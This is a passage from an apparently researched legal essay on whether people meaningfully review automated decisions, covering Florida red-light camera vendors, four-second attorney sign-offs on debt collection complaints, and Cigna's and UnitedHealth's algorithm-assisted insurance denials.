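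The Third District Court of Appeal upheld Jimenez's ticket in 2016. Logue's opinion relied on four conditions:

- The contract, the city's written guidelines and actual practice left ATS with essentially no discretion.
- ATS passed every close call to the police.
- A police officer made the actual decision on probable cause and on whether to issue the ticket.
- That decision was "a full, professional review by an identified officer who is responsible" for it, and who did not merely acquiesce in ATS's view.

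Logue examined whether the guidelines left ATS anything to judge. Under the main one, ATS staff checked whether the car's front tyres were behind the painted stop line when the light was red. ATS had suggested four possible lines, and the city had chosen that one. Staff sent the images to the police if the tyres were touching the line or if the guidelines did not cover the situation. ATS taught them "when in doubt, send it out".

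The court also had evidence of how the officer decided. Officer Jeanette Castro testified that the light had been red for 5.7 seconds, that the sign forbade the turn and that the car turned anyway. Across the programme, officers approved only 65% to 70% of the images ATS forwarded. The court scrutinised the officer's decision much more closely than the Tax Court scrutinises a supervisor's signature on a penalty.

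The Second District reached the same result three months later in the Oldsmar case, but Wallace did not think the facts of *Arem* were different enough to explain its outcome and openly disagreed with *Arem*. Officers in Oldsmar rejected about half of the events in the working queue and could also open the non-working queue.

There was less evidence about Tammy Vo Trinh's own ticket. An ATS manager explained the system, but Wallace's opinion reports no testimony from Deputy Jonathan Lopes, whose electronic signature was on the citation. Trinh's lawyer argued that nothing showed Lopes had done more than click. The rejection rate is fair evidence against the claim that Oldsmar's officers approved everything, but it cannot show that Lopes watched the video in her case. It is also only a rough measure of whether officers simply go along with the sorters, since they should reject many cases if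 the sorters are told to send them anything doubtful.

### What the Florida Supreme Court adopted

Jimenez appealed, and the Florida Supreme Court ruled against him in May 2018. By then he had dropped the argument that the city had unlawfully delegated its police power. He argued instead that "review" in the statute meant only checking that images were complete and usable. Justice Pariente (2018), in *Luis Torres Jimenez vs. State of Florida*, rejected that reading and held that a vendor may review images "for any purpose short of making the probable cause determination". A city may therefore have its vendor sort images under written guidelines before a trained officer decides. The court disapproved *Arem* to the extent that it conflicted with this ruling.

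The holding keeps two of Logue's conditions, the written guidelines and the officer's decision. It does not mention close calls or a full, professional review. Pariente describes both when setting out the facts and approves the Third District's decision, so they may still matter, but the court did not say that a city must satisfy them. The court also did not have to decide what happens if an officer clicks "accept" without watching the video. Such a ticket should fail because nobody with authority has determined probable cause, but a driver would have to prove that this happened.

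The court also declined to address whether ATS could print and mail the tickets and send the data to the court, even though in the same footnote it approved Logue's analysis of those questions "in full".

Even the guidelines have uncertain authority, because only two of the other six justices fully joined Pariente's opinion. A third agreed only with the result. Justice Canady wrote separately for himself and the other two. They did not consider the details of the city's relationship with its vendor critical, and would let a city use a vendor to screen images "in any way the local government sees fit" as long as the vendor did not issue citations.

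### After the click

The court in *Arem* treated the contractor's sorting before the officer's click and its paperwork afterward as parts of one improper delegation. Some trial judges had already objected to the paperwork alone. According to Florida's Ninth Judicial Circuit Court, an officer testified at a 2013 hearing in Orange County that she had made the decision herself, but the judge dismissed the ticket because the contractor had sent it to the court.

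According to Logue, only an officer may make the discretionary decision to issue a ticket, but delivering it is a "clerical and ministerial task" that any person or computer can perform. Otherwise, he wrote, officers would have to put the stamps on the envelopes themselves. Similarly, a judge who issues a writ does not have to print and mail it.

That is convincing for the notice, which follows directly from the click. The citation is a harder case because it comes about two months later, costs more and starts court proceedings. It also depends on the owner's failure to respond, which had not happened when the officer clicked. Judge Wells, who wrote separately in the Aventura case, thought a computer could handle this step because checking whether a response had arrived in time involved no discretion.

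But an owner may be silent because the notice never arrived. The clerk of court in Flagler County told FlaglerLive that she dismissed citations when her office's own mail to the same address came back undelivered. There had been 13 or 14 such cases in the previous month, down from 40 or 50. A purely mechanical step can evidently penalise the wrong people, and here a human caught some of the mistakes only after the citations had been issued.

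A reasonable test is whether the officer's decision and a fixed rule leave the software only one correct result. Mailing a notice passes, and so does raising the fine after 60 days of silence, provided the records are right. If the software had to judge whether an owner's affidavit was believable, it would be making a new decision. The system also makes a new decision when it recalculates the benefits order after the clerk has approved it.

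### Before the click

Each month, ATS put about 5,000 Aventura images into the working queue and 3,000 into the non-working queue. If officers approved 65% to 70% of the images in the working queue, they rejected about 1,500 to 1,750. ATS's sorters therefore removed more images than the officers did, although many of those 3,000 were misfires or showed green lights or illegible plates.

Others showed possible violations that the city had chosen not to pursue. Its guideline on right turns, for example, told ATS to forward cars that turned right on red at more than 15 miles per hour without stopping. WFSU reports that at oral argument Logue pressed the city's lawyer about a driver who turns right at ten miles per hour and whose case ATS puts in "the non-prosecute box". An ATS employee lets that driver go by applying the city's guideline, which works as a standing authorisation, and no officer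 decides the case.

Wells answered that a ticketed driver cannot complain about this, any more than a speeder can complain that the police did not stop other speeders. Pariente quoted the answer with approval. The answer works for traffic tickets because the people filtered out benefit, and an officer has looked at the case of everyone who is penalized. Pariente also noted that Jimenez had not alleged discrimination. A filter that dropped only drivers from wealthy neighbourhoods would raise a different objection.

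The answer fails when being filtered out is itself the harm. Suppose a city offers hardship grants, and a contractor decides which applications reach an official while the rest lapse. The lapsed applications are refused without a decision by anyone with authority, even though the official personally decides every grant.

A filter can also remove evidence from a case that reaches the official. The *Arem* court objected that ATS "controls what information is, or is not, made available for the officer's consideration". If ATS had forwarded the two photographs but not the video, and the video showed a flagman waving the car through, the officer could have studied the file carefully and still approved a bad ticket. In Aventura and Oldsmar the officers normally had the video, which is a large part of why their review was a meaningful check.

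Both cities could also check the filter. In Aventura, ATS reported a reason for each image it held back, and a police sergeant periodically looked through the report. Oldsmar's officers could open the non-working queue, though Wallace's opinion does not show how often they did. The filter's mistakes will stay hidden unless somebody regularly looks at a sample of what it removes.

### A sorter with no written rule

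ATS's sorters were people, and none of these courts considered sorting by trained software. Suppose Aventura replaced the sorters with a model trained on old tickets that scores each video, and the city forwarded everything above 0.6 to the officer. The officer's job would be unchanged, but Logue's first two conditions would be hard to meet. He could read the guidelines and check whether each left a simple yes or no, but a learned score has no such list to check. "When in doubt, send it out" also works only if the sorter can recognise doubt. A model may score an unusual scene well below 0.6, with no sign of doubt, when a person would have forwarded it.

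The city could restore some of this control by keeping the guidelines as the standard, testing the model against them, setting the threshold low and having officers watch a random sample of the rejected videos. That might make the sorting more consistent than tired employees could, but it still would not make each choice "ministerial" in Logue's sense. Under Pariente's opinion, the city would have to argue that a tested threshold amounts to sorting "in accordance with written guidelines". Under Canady's, the model would not matter as long as an officer issued the ticket.

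Canady's view is probably good enough for traffic tickets, since a sorting mistake usually means the city loses a fine or an officer loses a few minutes. The same view applied to the hardship grants would let the model turn people away without any human decision, or even a written rule they could challenge.

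## US debt lawsuits and letters that a lawyer must review

US courts require a lawyer to review a debt before a collection letter goes out in the lawyer's name. No statute states this duty explicitly. Courts inferred it from the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977, which forbids "false, deceptive, or misleading" statements in collecting a debt and lists as one example a false suggestion that a message comes from a lawyer. People who get a letter in a lawyer's name will assume that a lawyer has reviewed their debt, so the letter misleads them if no lawyer has, even if every figure in it is correct. Courts call the required review "meaningful attorney involvement", and some also require it for complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit.

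### A million debtors and one signature

The leading case, *Clomon v. Jackson* (Cabranes, 1993), began with a $9.42 debt for magazines. In 1991 Christ Clomon received six letters about the debt, five of them on the letterhead of a lawyer, Philip Jackson, with a copy of his signature. According to Judge Cabranes's opinion, the publisher gave a collection agency computer tapes of overdue accounts, and the agency's computer merged each debtor's details into a form letter, printed it and put it in an envelope. If the debtor did not answer, the computer sent the next letter on a fixed schedule. About a million debtors a year received letters this way.

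Jackson was the agency's part-time general counsel. He had approved the form letters and the procedure for sending them, but he had never seen Clomon's file and did not know who received the letters. One letter stated that he had told the agency it could "lawfully undertake collection activity to collect your debt".

The Second Circuit held that the letters were not "from" Jackson in any meaningful sense. In its view, a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer controlled or supervised the process of sending the letter and formed an opinion about how to handle that debtor's case. The court judged this by what the "least sophisticated consumer" would believe, a standard that protects gullible readers but does not accept bizarre misreadings. The court accepted Jackson's point that small debts may be worth collecting only by mass mailing, but it did not think this excused a misleading letter.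 Jackson had in effect given a standing authorisation, which did not count as forming a judgment about any individual debt.

In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, Judge McNulty (2014) recounts how the lawyer in *Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002) reviewed accounts. The creditor sent account data on a disk, and the law firm's computers checked it for bankruptcies and other problems. The lawyer then glanced at nearly every printout, perhaps for a few seconds each. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, called this a "veneer" of compliance. The lawyer had looked for errors in the data but had not chosen who would get a letter or assessed whether any debt was valid.

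In *Miller v. Wolpoff & Abramson* (2003), the Second Circuit declined to set a minimum standard for how much review a lawyer must do, and sent the case back for more evidence. According to New York Legal Ethics' *Second Circuit Orders Discovery on Debt Collection Practices*, the debtor believed that one of the two law firms involved took in more than 55,000 new accounts a month.

Judge Roslynn Mauskopf then held a trial in *Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz* (2009) and came close to setting a minimum standard for a lawyer's review. As McNulty summarises the ruling, the lawyer should at least have read the agreement for the department store card on which the debt was owed and the store's file on its attempts to collect. He had read neither, and he and his partner had signed 211 collection letters on the same day. Another law firm had reviewed the information before passing the case on, but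 Mauskopf held that another lawyer's review could not replace the signer's own.

### Four seconds

In *Bock*, software did most of the work and recorded how little the lawyer did. Midland Funding bought Daniel Bock's credit card debt and hired Pressler and Pressler, a New Jersey collection firm, to recover $8,021.57.

Midland sent the account data electronically, and Pressler staff who were not lawyers checked that it was complete. An outside vendor's software looked for signs that Bock was dead, bankrupt or without a valid address. Pressler's own system repeated many of these checks and also checked whether he had hired a lawyer or made a payment. The system then filled in a collection letter, which the firm mailed on 15 September 2011. The letter included a notice that no lawyer had personally reviewed the account.

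After 35 days without payment, two more teams of non-lawyers checked details such as the county and whether the deadline for suing had expired. The second team generated a complaint from a standard form and queued it for Ralph Gulko, the lawyer who approved all the firm's New Jersey complaints. One of Gulko's two monitors showed the draft complaint, and the other showed a summary of the data with any warnings from the earlier checks. If the complaint matched the summary and there were no warnings, he typed "GD", for "good", which added his electronic signature and sent the complaint for filing.

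Gulko approved Bock's complaint on 20 October, and the firm filed it the next day. Computer records showed that the file had been open for four seconds, and Gulko gave the same figure in his sworn statement, so nobody disputed it. He reviewed 673 complaints that day and rejected 10. Even if he had done nothing else for eight hours, he would have had about 43 seconds for each. On an average day he reviewed 300 to 400 complaints, and on some days as many as 1,000.

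McNulty did not object to the automation. The Act, he wrote, "does not mandate drudgery or enshrine outmoded business methods". But he held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer who signed it has done two things:

- drafted the complaint or carefully reviewed it
- made an inquiry, reasonable in the circumstances, that supports a good-faith belief that the claim is sound in fact and law

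McNulty based this on court rules about what a lawyer certifies by signing a complaint. The test sets no minimum time, and he acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree about how much review is enough, but he found that four seconds was too little.

The documents Gulko did not see probably matter as much as the four seconds he spent on the review. The complaint first alleged that Midland now owned Bock's account, but nobody at Pressler had seen the document that transferred it or read the card agreement. Gulko could not have learned whether Midland owned the debt by looking at his screens for longer. McNulty indicated that he might have given the four seconds less weight if Gulko had known the contents of these documents from some other source. In his short review, Gulko also missed a mistake that was on the screen. The form described the account as belonging to "the defendant(s)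 HSBC BANK NEVADA", although the bank was not a defendant.

The time a file is open is the longest anyone could have spent reading it there. A very short time can therefore rule out a careful review, but a long time proves little because the lawyer may have been doing something else. Review time matters in debt collection, unlike in a supervisor's approval of a tax penalty, because the claim is that the signature gave a false impression of what the lawyer had done. Review times have also become an issue in disputes over health insurance denials.

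### What Bock won

Pressler appealed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that enforces the Act, supported Bock and argued that four seconds was too short "under any conceivable standard", according to insideARM's *CFPB Files Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case*. While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court held in *Spokeo* (2016) that breaking a procedural rule does not by itself give someone the right to sue in federal court. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, therefore did not rule on whether four seconds was enough. Judge Rendell (2016), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, sent the case back for McNulty to decide whether Bock had suffered a concrete harm.

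Pressler argued that Bock had not been harmed. Bock did not deny owing the money or complain that he had been sued by the wrong creditor, for the wrong amount, or in the wrong place. The firm argued that a poor review could have harmed only its client, which might not have got the legal work it paid for.

Judge McNulty (2017), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, disagreed and restored the judgment. A debtor who wrongly believes that a lawyer has found the claim sound may pay for a lawyer in response, or accept a bad settlement because a lawyer costs too much. But McNulty also made clear that the Act entitles consumers "not to attorney review, but to truthful information" about whether a review took place.

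Bock received $1,000, the most the Act allows without proof of actual loss. He had already settled the original lawsuit for $3,000, and the ruling did not undo that settlement. A debt lawsuit that no lawyer properly reviewed can still succeed, unlike a Florida traffic ticket issued without authority. The firm may only have to pay the debtor some money for falsely implying that a lawyer had properly reviewed the lawsuit.

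A collection agency can also avoid the duty, at least for letters, by writing in its own name without mentioning a lawyer. It then makes no claim that a lawyer reviewed the letter, so it can automate the whole process. A law firm has more trouble avoiding the duty. In *Lesher* (2011), the Third Circuit gave no effect to a disclaimer on the back of a law firm's letter.

Consumer Financial Services Law (2016) describes a string of later decisions in New Jersey that refused to extend *Bock*. In one, the court called the debtor's allegations speculative because they did not state how many lawyers the firm employed, how many had reviewed the complaint or how long the review had taken. A debtor can rarely know these facts before the firm has to hand over its records, but this debtor needed them for the case to reach that stage.

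### The Bureau's two cases

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued a Georgia collection firm in July 2014. It alleged that a small group of lawyers had filed tens of thousands of lawsuits a year from 2009 through 2013, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Frederick J. Hanna & Associates* (2015). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor puts the alleged total at about 350,000. The Bureau also claimed that the lawyers spent less than a minute on each lawsuit, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Federal Court Splits the Difference With CFPB Debt-Collection Claims* (2015).

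Hanna argued that no one could sue over a lack of meaningful attorney involvement. The court refused to dismiss the case in July 2015, and the firm settled. The settlement became final on 6 January 2016 (Venable, *Law Firm Settles CFPB Lawsuit on Debt Collection*, 2016), with a penalty of $3.1 million (Collection Advisor, *CFPB vs Hanna Settled in $3.1 Million Consent Order*). Because there was no trial, no court decided whether the lawyers spent under a minute or whether that would have been too little.

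The Bureau's case against Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, an Ohio law firm, went to trial, and the Bureau lost. Between July 2011 and October 2017, Weltman sent 4.2 million demand letters headed "Attorneys at Law". According to Judge Nugent (2018), in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A*, the firm did not require a lawyer to review each account. Its lawyers formed no professional judgment about whether a debt was valid or whether to send a letter. Software loaded and screened the data, and a letter went out two or three days later.

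Weltman defended itself by citing its lawyers' work on the process surrounding individual accounts. They vetted the creditors, obtained warranties that the debts were valid and examined samples of the account documents. They wrote the letter and the criteria that outside vendors used to filter out people who should not receive it. They also drafted and enforced hundreds of internal policies. An advisory jury, whose answers did not bind the judge, found that the letter was misleading but that the Bureau had not proved the lawyers lacked meaningful involvement. Nugent accepted only the second finding and ruled for the firm.

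This is hard to reconcile with *Clomon*, because Jackson had also approved the letters and the procedure. The cases differ in that Weltman's lawyers did much more than Jackson, who had almost no day-to-day role. Weltman's letters also had no individual lawyer's signature and did not mention legal action. But the outcome also depended on how the court framed the question. Nugent asked whether lawyers were involved in "the debt collection process", and they plainly were. If he had asked whether a lawyer had formed an opinion about each debtor's case, as *Clomon* did, the firm's own evidence would have settled the question against it.

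Nugent added that the Bureau would have lost anyway, because it had no evidence that the mention of lawyers affected anyone's decision to pay. This seems too strong. Some of Weltman's training manuals warned that certain consumers may have prioritised the debts it was collecting because a law firm was better placed to sue. The Bureau also had a survey in which 40% of people shown the letter thought a lawyer had reviewed the account, compared with 20% of those shown a version headed "collection services". Nugent rejected the survey, partly because it never defined "reviewed". The professor who designed it had left much of the work to others, but testified that he was "meaningfully involved" because they worked under his guidance. Weltman's defence of its letters was much the same.

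*Weltman* is weaker support for automated lawsuits than for automated letters. The firm's lawyers had to review a consumer's account before it could sue.

### A safe harbour that nobody wanted

In May 2019 the Bureau proposed a safe harbour that would protect lawyers from claims of this kind over court papers. Consumer Finance Monitor's *The CFPB's Final Collections Rule* (2020) reproduces the proposed text. To qualify, a lawyer would have to draft or review the document, "personally" review information supporting it, and determine that, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge, the claims in it had a basis in law and evidence. The proposal was looser than two of the Bureau's earlier settlements, which specified the documents lawyers must read and the legal issues they must consider.

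The word "personally" would have barred a firm from relying on its staff's review alone. But the proposal did not specify what information the lawyer had to see, so Gulko could have argued that the summary on his second monitor was enough. He would still have had to explain how he reached a conclusion in four seconds.

Consumer groups objected to this vagueness. April Kuehnhoff of the National Consumer Law Center called the proposal "so vague as to be a meaningless requirement" (Bloomberg Law, *CFPB Debt Collection Rule Sets Up Long Fight for Attorneys*). The consumer organisation CRL, writing with civil rights groups, wanted a strong review requirement to reduce serious errors in collection lawsuits (CRL 2019). Industry groups opposed the safe harbour for other reasons. They doubted that the Act supported the doctrine or that the Bureau had authority to write such a rule, and they feared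 that accepting it would interfere with the practice of law and lead to more litigation.

The Bureau dropped the provision from its final rule in 2020, and the National Creditors Bar Association's *CFPB Publishes Final Rule on Debt Collection Practices* called this "a major victory". The victory was only partial, because the Bureau also restated its view that the doctrine has a valid basis in the Act. Firms could still be sued, and they had no list of steps that would protect them.

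### Whether earlier checks count

Collection firms have a reasonable case for counting the work that staff and software do before the lawyer sees a file toward the required review. Most consumer debts raise the same few legal questions, and a program that looks for bankruptcies applies the same test to every account. A lawyer who writes good criteria may protect more debtors than one who skims every file. Lawyers in other fields also rely on assistants to collect facts.

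The objection is that a screen catches only the problems it was designed to catch. Pressler ran about half a dozen rounds of checks before Gulko saw the complaint, comparing the creditor's data with lists of bankruptcies and deaths and with the firm's own records. No number of these checks could have revealed that Midland did not own the account. A lawyer's signature also signifies to the debtor that a lawyer has exercised judgment, not just that the firm has a careful process.

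Part of this dispute disappears if the lawyer uses the earlier work as information and still makes the decision. Suppose a debt buyer acquires 5,000 accounts in one sale, under the same card agreement. A lawyer spends a morning reading the agreement and the sale contract, which answers the questions common to all 5,000 debtors. She then spends a minute on each complaint, checking that it is correct and that the account is on the list of those sold. This could probably satisfy McNulty's test, which requires an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances. Mauskopf's test would also require her to open the creditor's file on each debtor. If an assistant had done the morning's reading instead and merely ticked a box marked "ownership verified", the lawyer would be much closer to Gulko's position.

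A later Second Circuit ruling was more favorable to the firms. The law firm Orrick (2023) reports that a debtor challenged a lawyer's review of a collection letter because non-lawyers or software had performed several steps and others could have taken very little time. The court held that, even if this was true, it did not refute the lawyer's statement that he had made a meaningful legal analysis of the account and formed an opinion. Debtors therefore have the heavy burden of finding specific evidence to contradict the lawyer. Bock had such evidence because Pressler's computers recorded how long the file was open. A firm that keeps no such record may be safer in court, even if its lawyers read no more than Gulko did.

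## US health insurance denials that a doctor must make

Health insurers refuse to pay for some treatments on the grounds that they are not "medically necessary". Many US states require a clinician to make that decision. Statutes and regulations state this duty directly, and insurers often repeat it in their policies, whereas in debt collection, courts inferred the lawyer's duty from what a signature implies.

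California's older rule, section 1367.01(e) of its Health and Safety Code, provides that "[n]o individual, other than a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional", may deny or modify a request for care for reasons of medical necessity. The professional must also be "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California quotes the rule in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

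Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65. If a plan expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary, even in part, a federal rule, 42 CFR 422.566(d), requires a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise to review the case "before the MA organization issues the organization determination decision". This is about as close as US law comes to explicitly requiring human oversight before execution.

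The federal rule is clearer about timing but requires less of the clinician, who only has to review a refusal that the plan already expects to issue. California requires the clinician to make the decision to refuse. Neither provision lists what the clinician must read. Since 2024, a separate federal provision has required Medicare Advantage plans to consider the patient's medical history, the treating physician's recommendations and the clinical notes.

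### Fifty denials in ten seconds

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. Cheryl Dopke, a Cigna medical director (a doctor who reviews claims), signed the denial letter. According to ProPublica, which investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum in 2023, Dopke denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

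The system behind the letter is called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. As former employees described it to ProPublica, it works like this:

1. Cigna draws up a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses that justify each one.
2. Software compares each claim with the list.
3. If the diagnosis does not match, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director.
4. The medical director signs a batch of denials electronically, without opening any patient's file.

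One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that a batch of 50 denials took about ten seconds: "We literally click and submit."

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. Three of the doctors made about 264,000 of the denials. Dopke alone made 121,000, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed. At one minute each, her denials would have taken about 2,000 hours, more than the 1,416 hours in January and February 2022.

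The average of 1.2 seconds probably makes the review look more thorough than it was. It is the total time divided by the number of claims, so it does not show that a doctor looked at each claim. By contrast, Ralph Gulko, the debt collection lawyer in *Bock*, had each complaint on his screen for a few seconds.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who helped develop PxDx, defended it as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to deny, some of them for unneeded or even harmful care. An ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims without looking at them. The duty to involve a doctor therefore protected patients with small bills, even when no doctor saw their claims, because it made denials expensive. Batch signing removed most of that expense. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating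 in 2014 that it would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said it was "incorrect" to say the system lets doctors reject claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to explain further. Cigna later called the article "misleading and inflammatory" in court, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

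Cigna also pointed out that PxDx reviews happen after treatment, so they deny payment, not care. That is a fair point about the size of the harm. The material action is the refusal to pay, and a doctor signed before it took effect, so the dispute is over whether signing a batch amounts to deciding the claims in it, not over timing. The Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law, which expects them to be objective and flexible in each case.

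Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. He had learned of his deficiency from the test itself. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. An individual review by a doctor can also go badly wrong, though this one at least gave a reason he could challenge.

### A medical director who pushes the button

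Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They claimed that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits, breached its duties as administrator of their employers' health plans, and violated California's Unfair Competition Law by ignoring section 1367.01(e). Their plans provided that a medical director would determine medical necessity.

Cigna replied that its medical directors had made the denials, since the plaintiffs themselves said that doctors used the PxDx algorithm to issue them. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument, holding that Cigna could not read the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Courts often defer to a plan administrator's interpretation, but Drozd thought Cigna's conflicted with the plans' plain language even under the most deferential standard.

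Drozd reached the same result under section 1367.01(e). Because the doctors allegedly spent 1.2 seconds on each request, he wrote, they could not even provide oversight of the algorithm. Cigna might also have argued that the section forbids any "individual" other than a clinician to deny care, and that software is not an individual. In *Walquist*, the Tax Court relied partly on that word to hold that a computer-generated penalty needed no human approval. Drozd instead read the section to require that a clinician make the denial. This seems the better reading of a rule about medical competence, since it would be odd to forbid a clerk to deny care but allow a program to do so.

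The ruling came before any trial, and Drozd had to assume the allegations were true. It establishes that batch signing of the kind alleged would not be a doctor's decision, but leaves open whether Cigna's doctors worked that way.

The ruling also shows that a plaintiff's ability to sue can depend on records that only the insurer holds. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient, and that Cigna had sent no such letters to three of the plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung. The three had no evidence to the contrary, so they could not pursue the two claims about PxDx. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx. He said he learned what it meant only from the ProPublica article in 2023. Because of the letter, his state-law claim was too late, but his claim for breach of duty survived.

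The court dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend, because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. The surviving claims could lead to an injunction that changes how Cigna processes insurance claims. As in *Bock*, the plaintiffs could win on the missing review and still owe their bills.

By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs were left, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses were testifying once for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to approve a class of 3 million members. Under the proposed timetable, the two sides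 would finish arguing about the class in March 2027.

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm." The label hardly matters under the older California rule, which concerns whether a clinician denied the claim. It could matter more under newer laws that regulate particular kinds of software.

### When the patient should go home

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for almost a year of further care, until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023. The timing of a denial is more serious here than with PxDx because coverage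 ends while the patient is still in a nursing facility and may have to leave.

The case concerns nH Predict, a tool from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' decisions. Their complaint also alleged that employees who departed from the estimates faced discipline or dismissal, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. According to the newsletter, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length.

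UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a very different account, based on statements by its staff. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities. They may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs to be in the facility.

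Even on this account, the tool has some influence on denials. Suppose two patients are recovering at the same rate, but nH Predict estimates 14 days for one and 30 for the other. If the coordinator schedules each review around the estimate, the first patient faces a possible denial about two weeks before the second. A physician may judge both cases carefully, but the software has affected when each patient has to prove they still need care. UnitedHealth says that the coordinator is responsible for the schedule and uses clinical judgment. That answer is much weaker if the coordinator's performance is measured against the estimate.

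In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith survived. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) quotes the promise they rest on: "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". The promise does not reserve denials to physicians, so the plaintiffs will probably have to show that the software effectively made the decisions, not just that a nurse did.

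The plaintiffs also want to recover part of their premiums, arguing that a policy without the promised review was worth less than they paid. This claim would not require them to prove that each patient needed more care. UnitedHealth wants to use the filed-rate doctrine as a defence, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) argued in August that UnitedHealth had raised this defence too late.

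Discovery has not yet publicly settled who decided. By February 2026 UnitedHealth had produced nearly 55,000 pages, but it objected to many of the plaintiffs' requests. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required much more in March:

- documents on how nH Predict works and whether UnitedHealth designed it to supplant physicians' decisions
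- policies and training for nursing facility claims from 2017 onwards, before UnitedHealth began to use the tool
- projected savings on post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay
- performance, pay and disciplinary records for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on that care
- documents from the internal board that reviews the company's use of AI

UnitedHealth did not have to hand over the tool's source code, rules or data. Source code can show how the tool reaches 14 days, but the personnel records may be more useful because they might show whether a coordinator could safely disagree with that number.

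The order also cites a Senate investigation finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' theory, but also with physicians personally applying stricter standards. The court deferred the question of whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a September 2026 deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

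The "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict is the approximate share of appealed denials that were overturned, according to a complaint that also alleges only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals, 180 reversals and 99,800 denials never appealed. The patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest, so the true error rate could be far lower. But the figures suggest that appeals are a poor substitute for a proper decision beforehand. Cigna likewise expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

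### SB 1120 and the laws that followed

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), passed in 2024 and in effect since January 2025, applies to insurers that use an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to review medical necessity. Under the Act, such a tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based on medical necessity. Cigna's objection to the word "algorithm" would not help it much, because a program that compares claims with a list is still a software tool.

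SB 1120 largely repeats section 1367.01(e) on who may decide. Its main addition is that the clinician must decide by reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The software must also use individual clinical information and may not rely solely on group data. A doctor who signs fifty denials without opening a file would fail the review requirement however one defines "deny", whereas under the older rule Drozd had to determine that pushing a button was not a decision.

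Three states passed related laws in 2025, each with a different emphasis.

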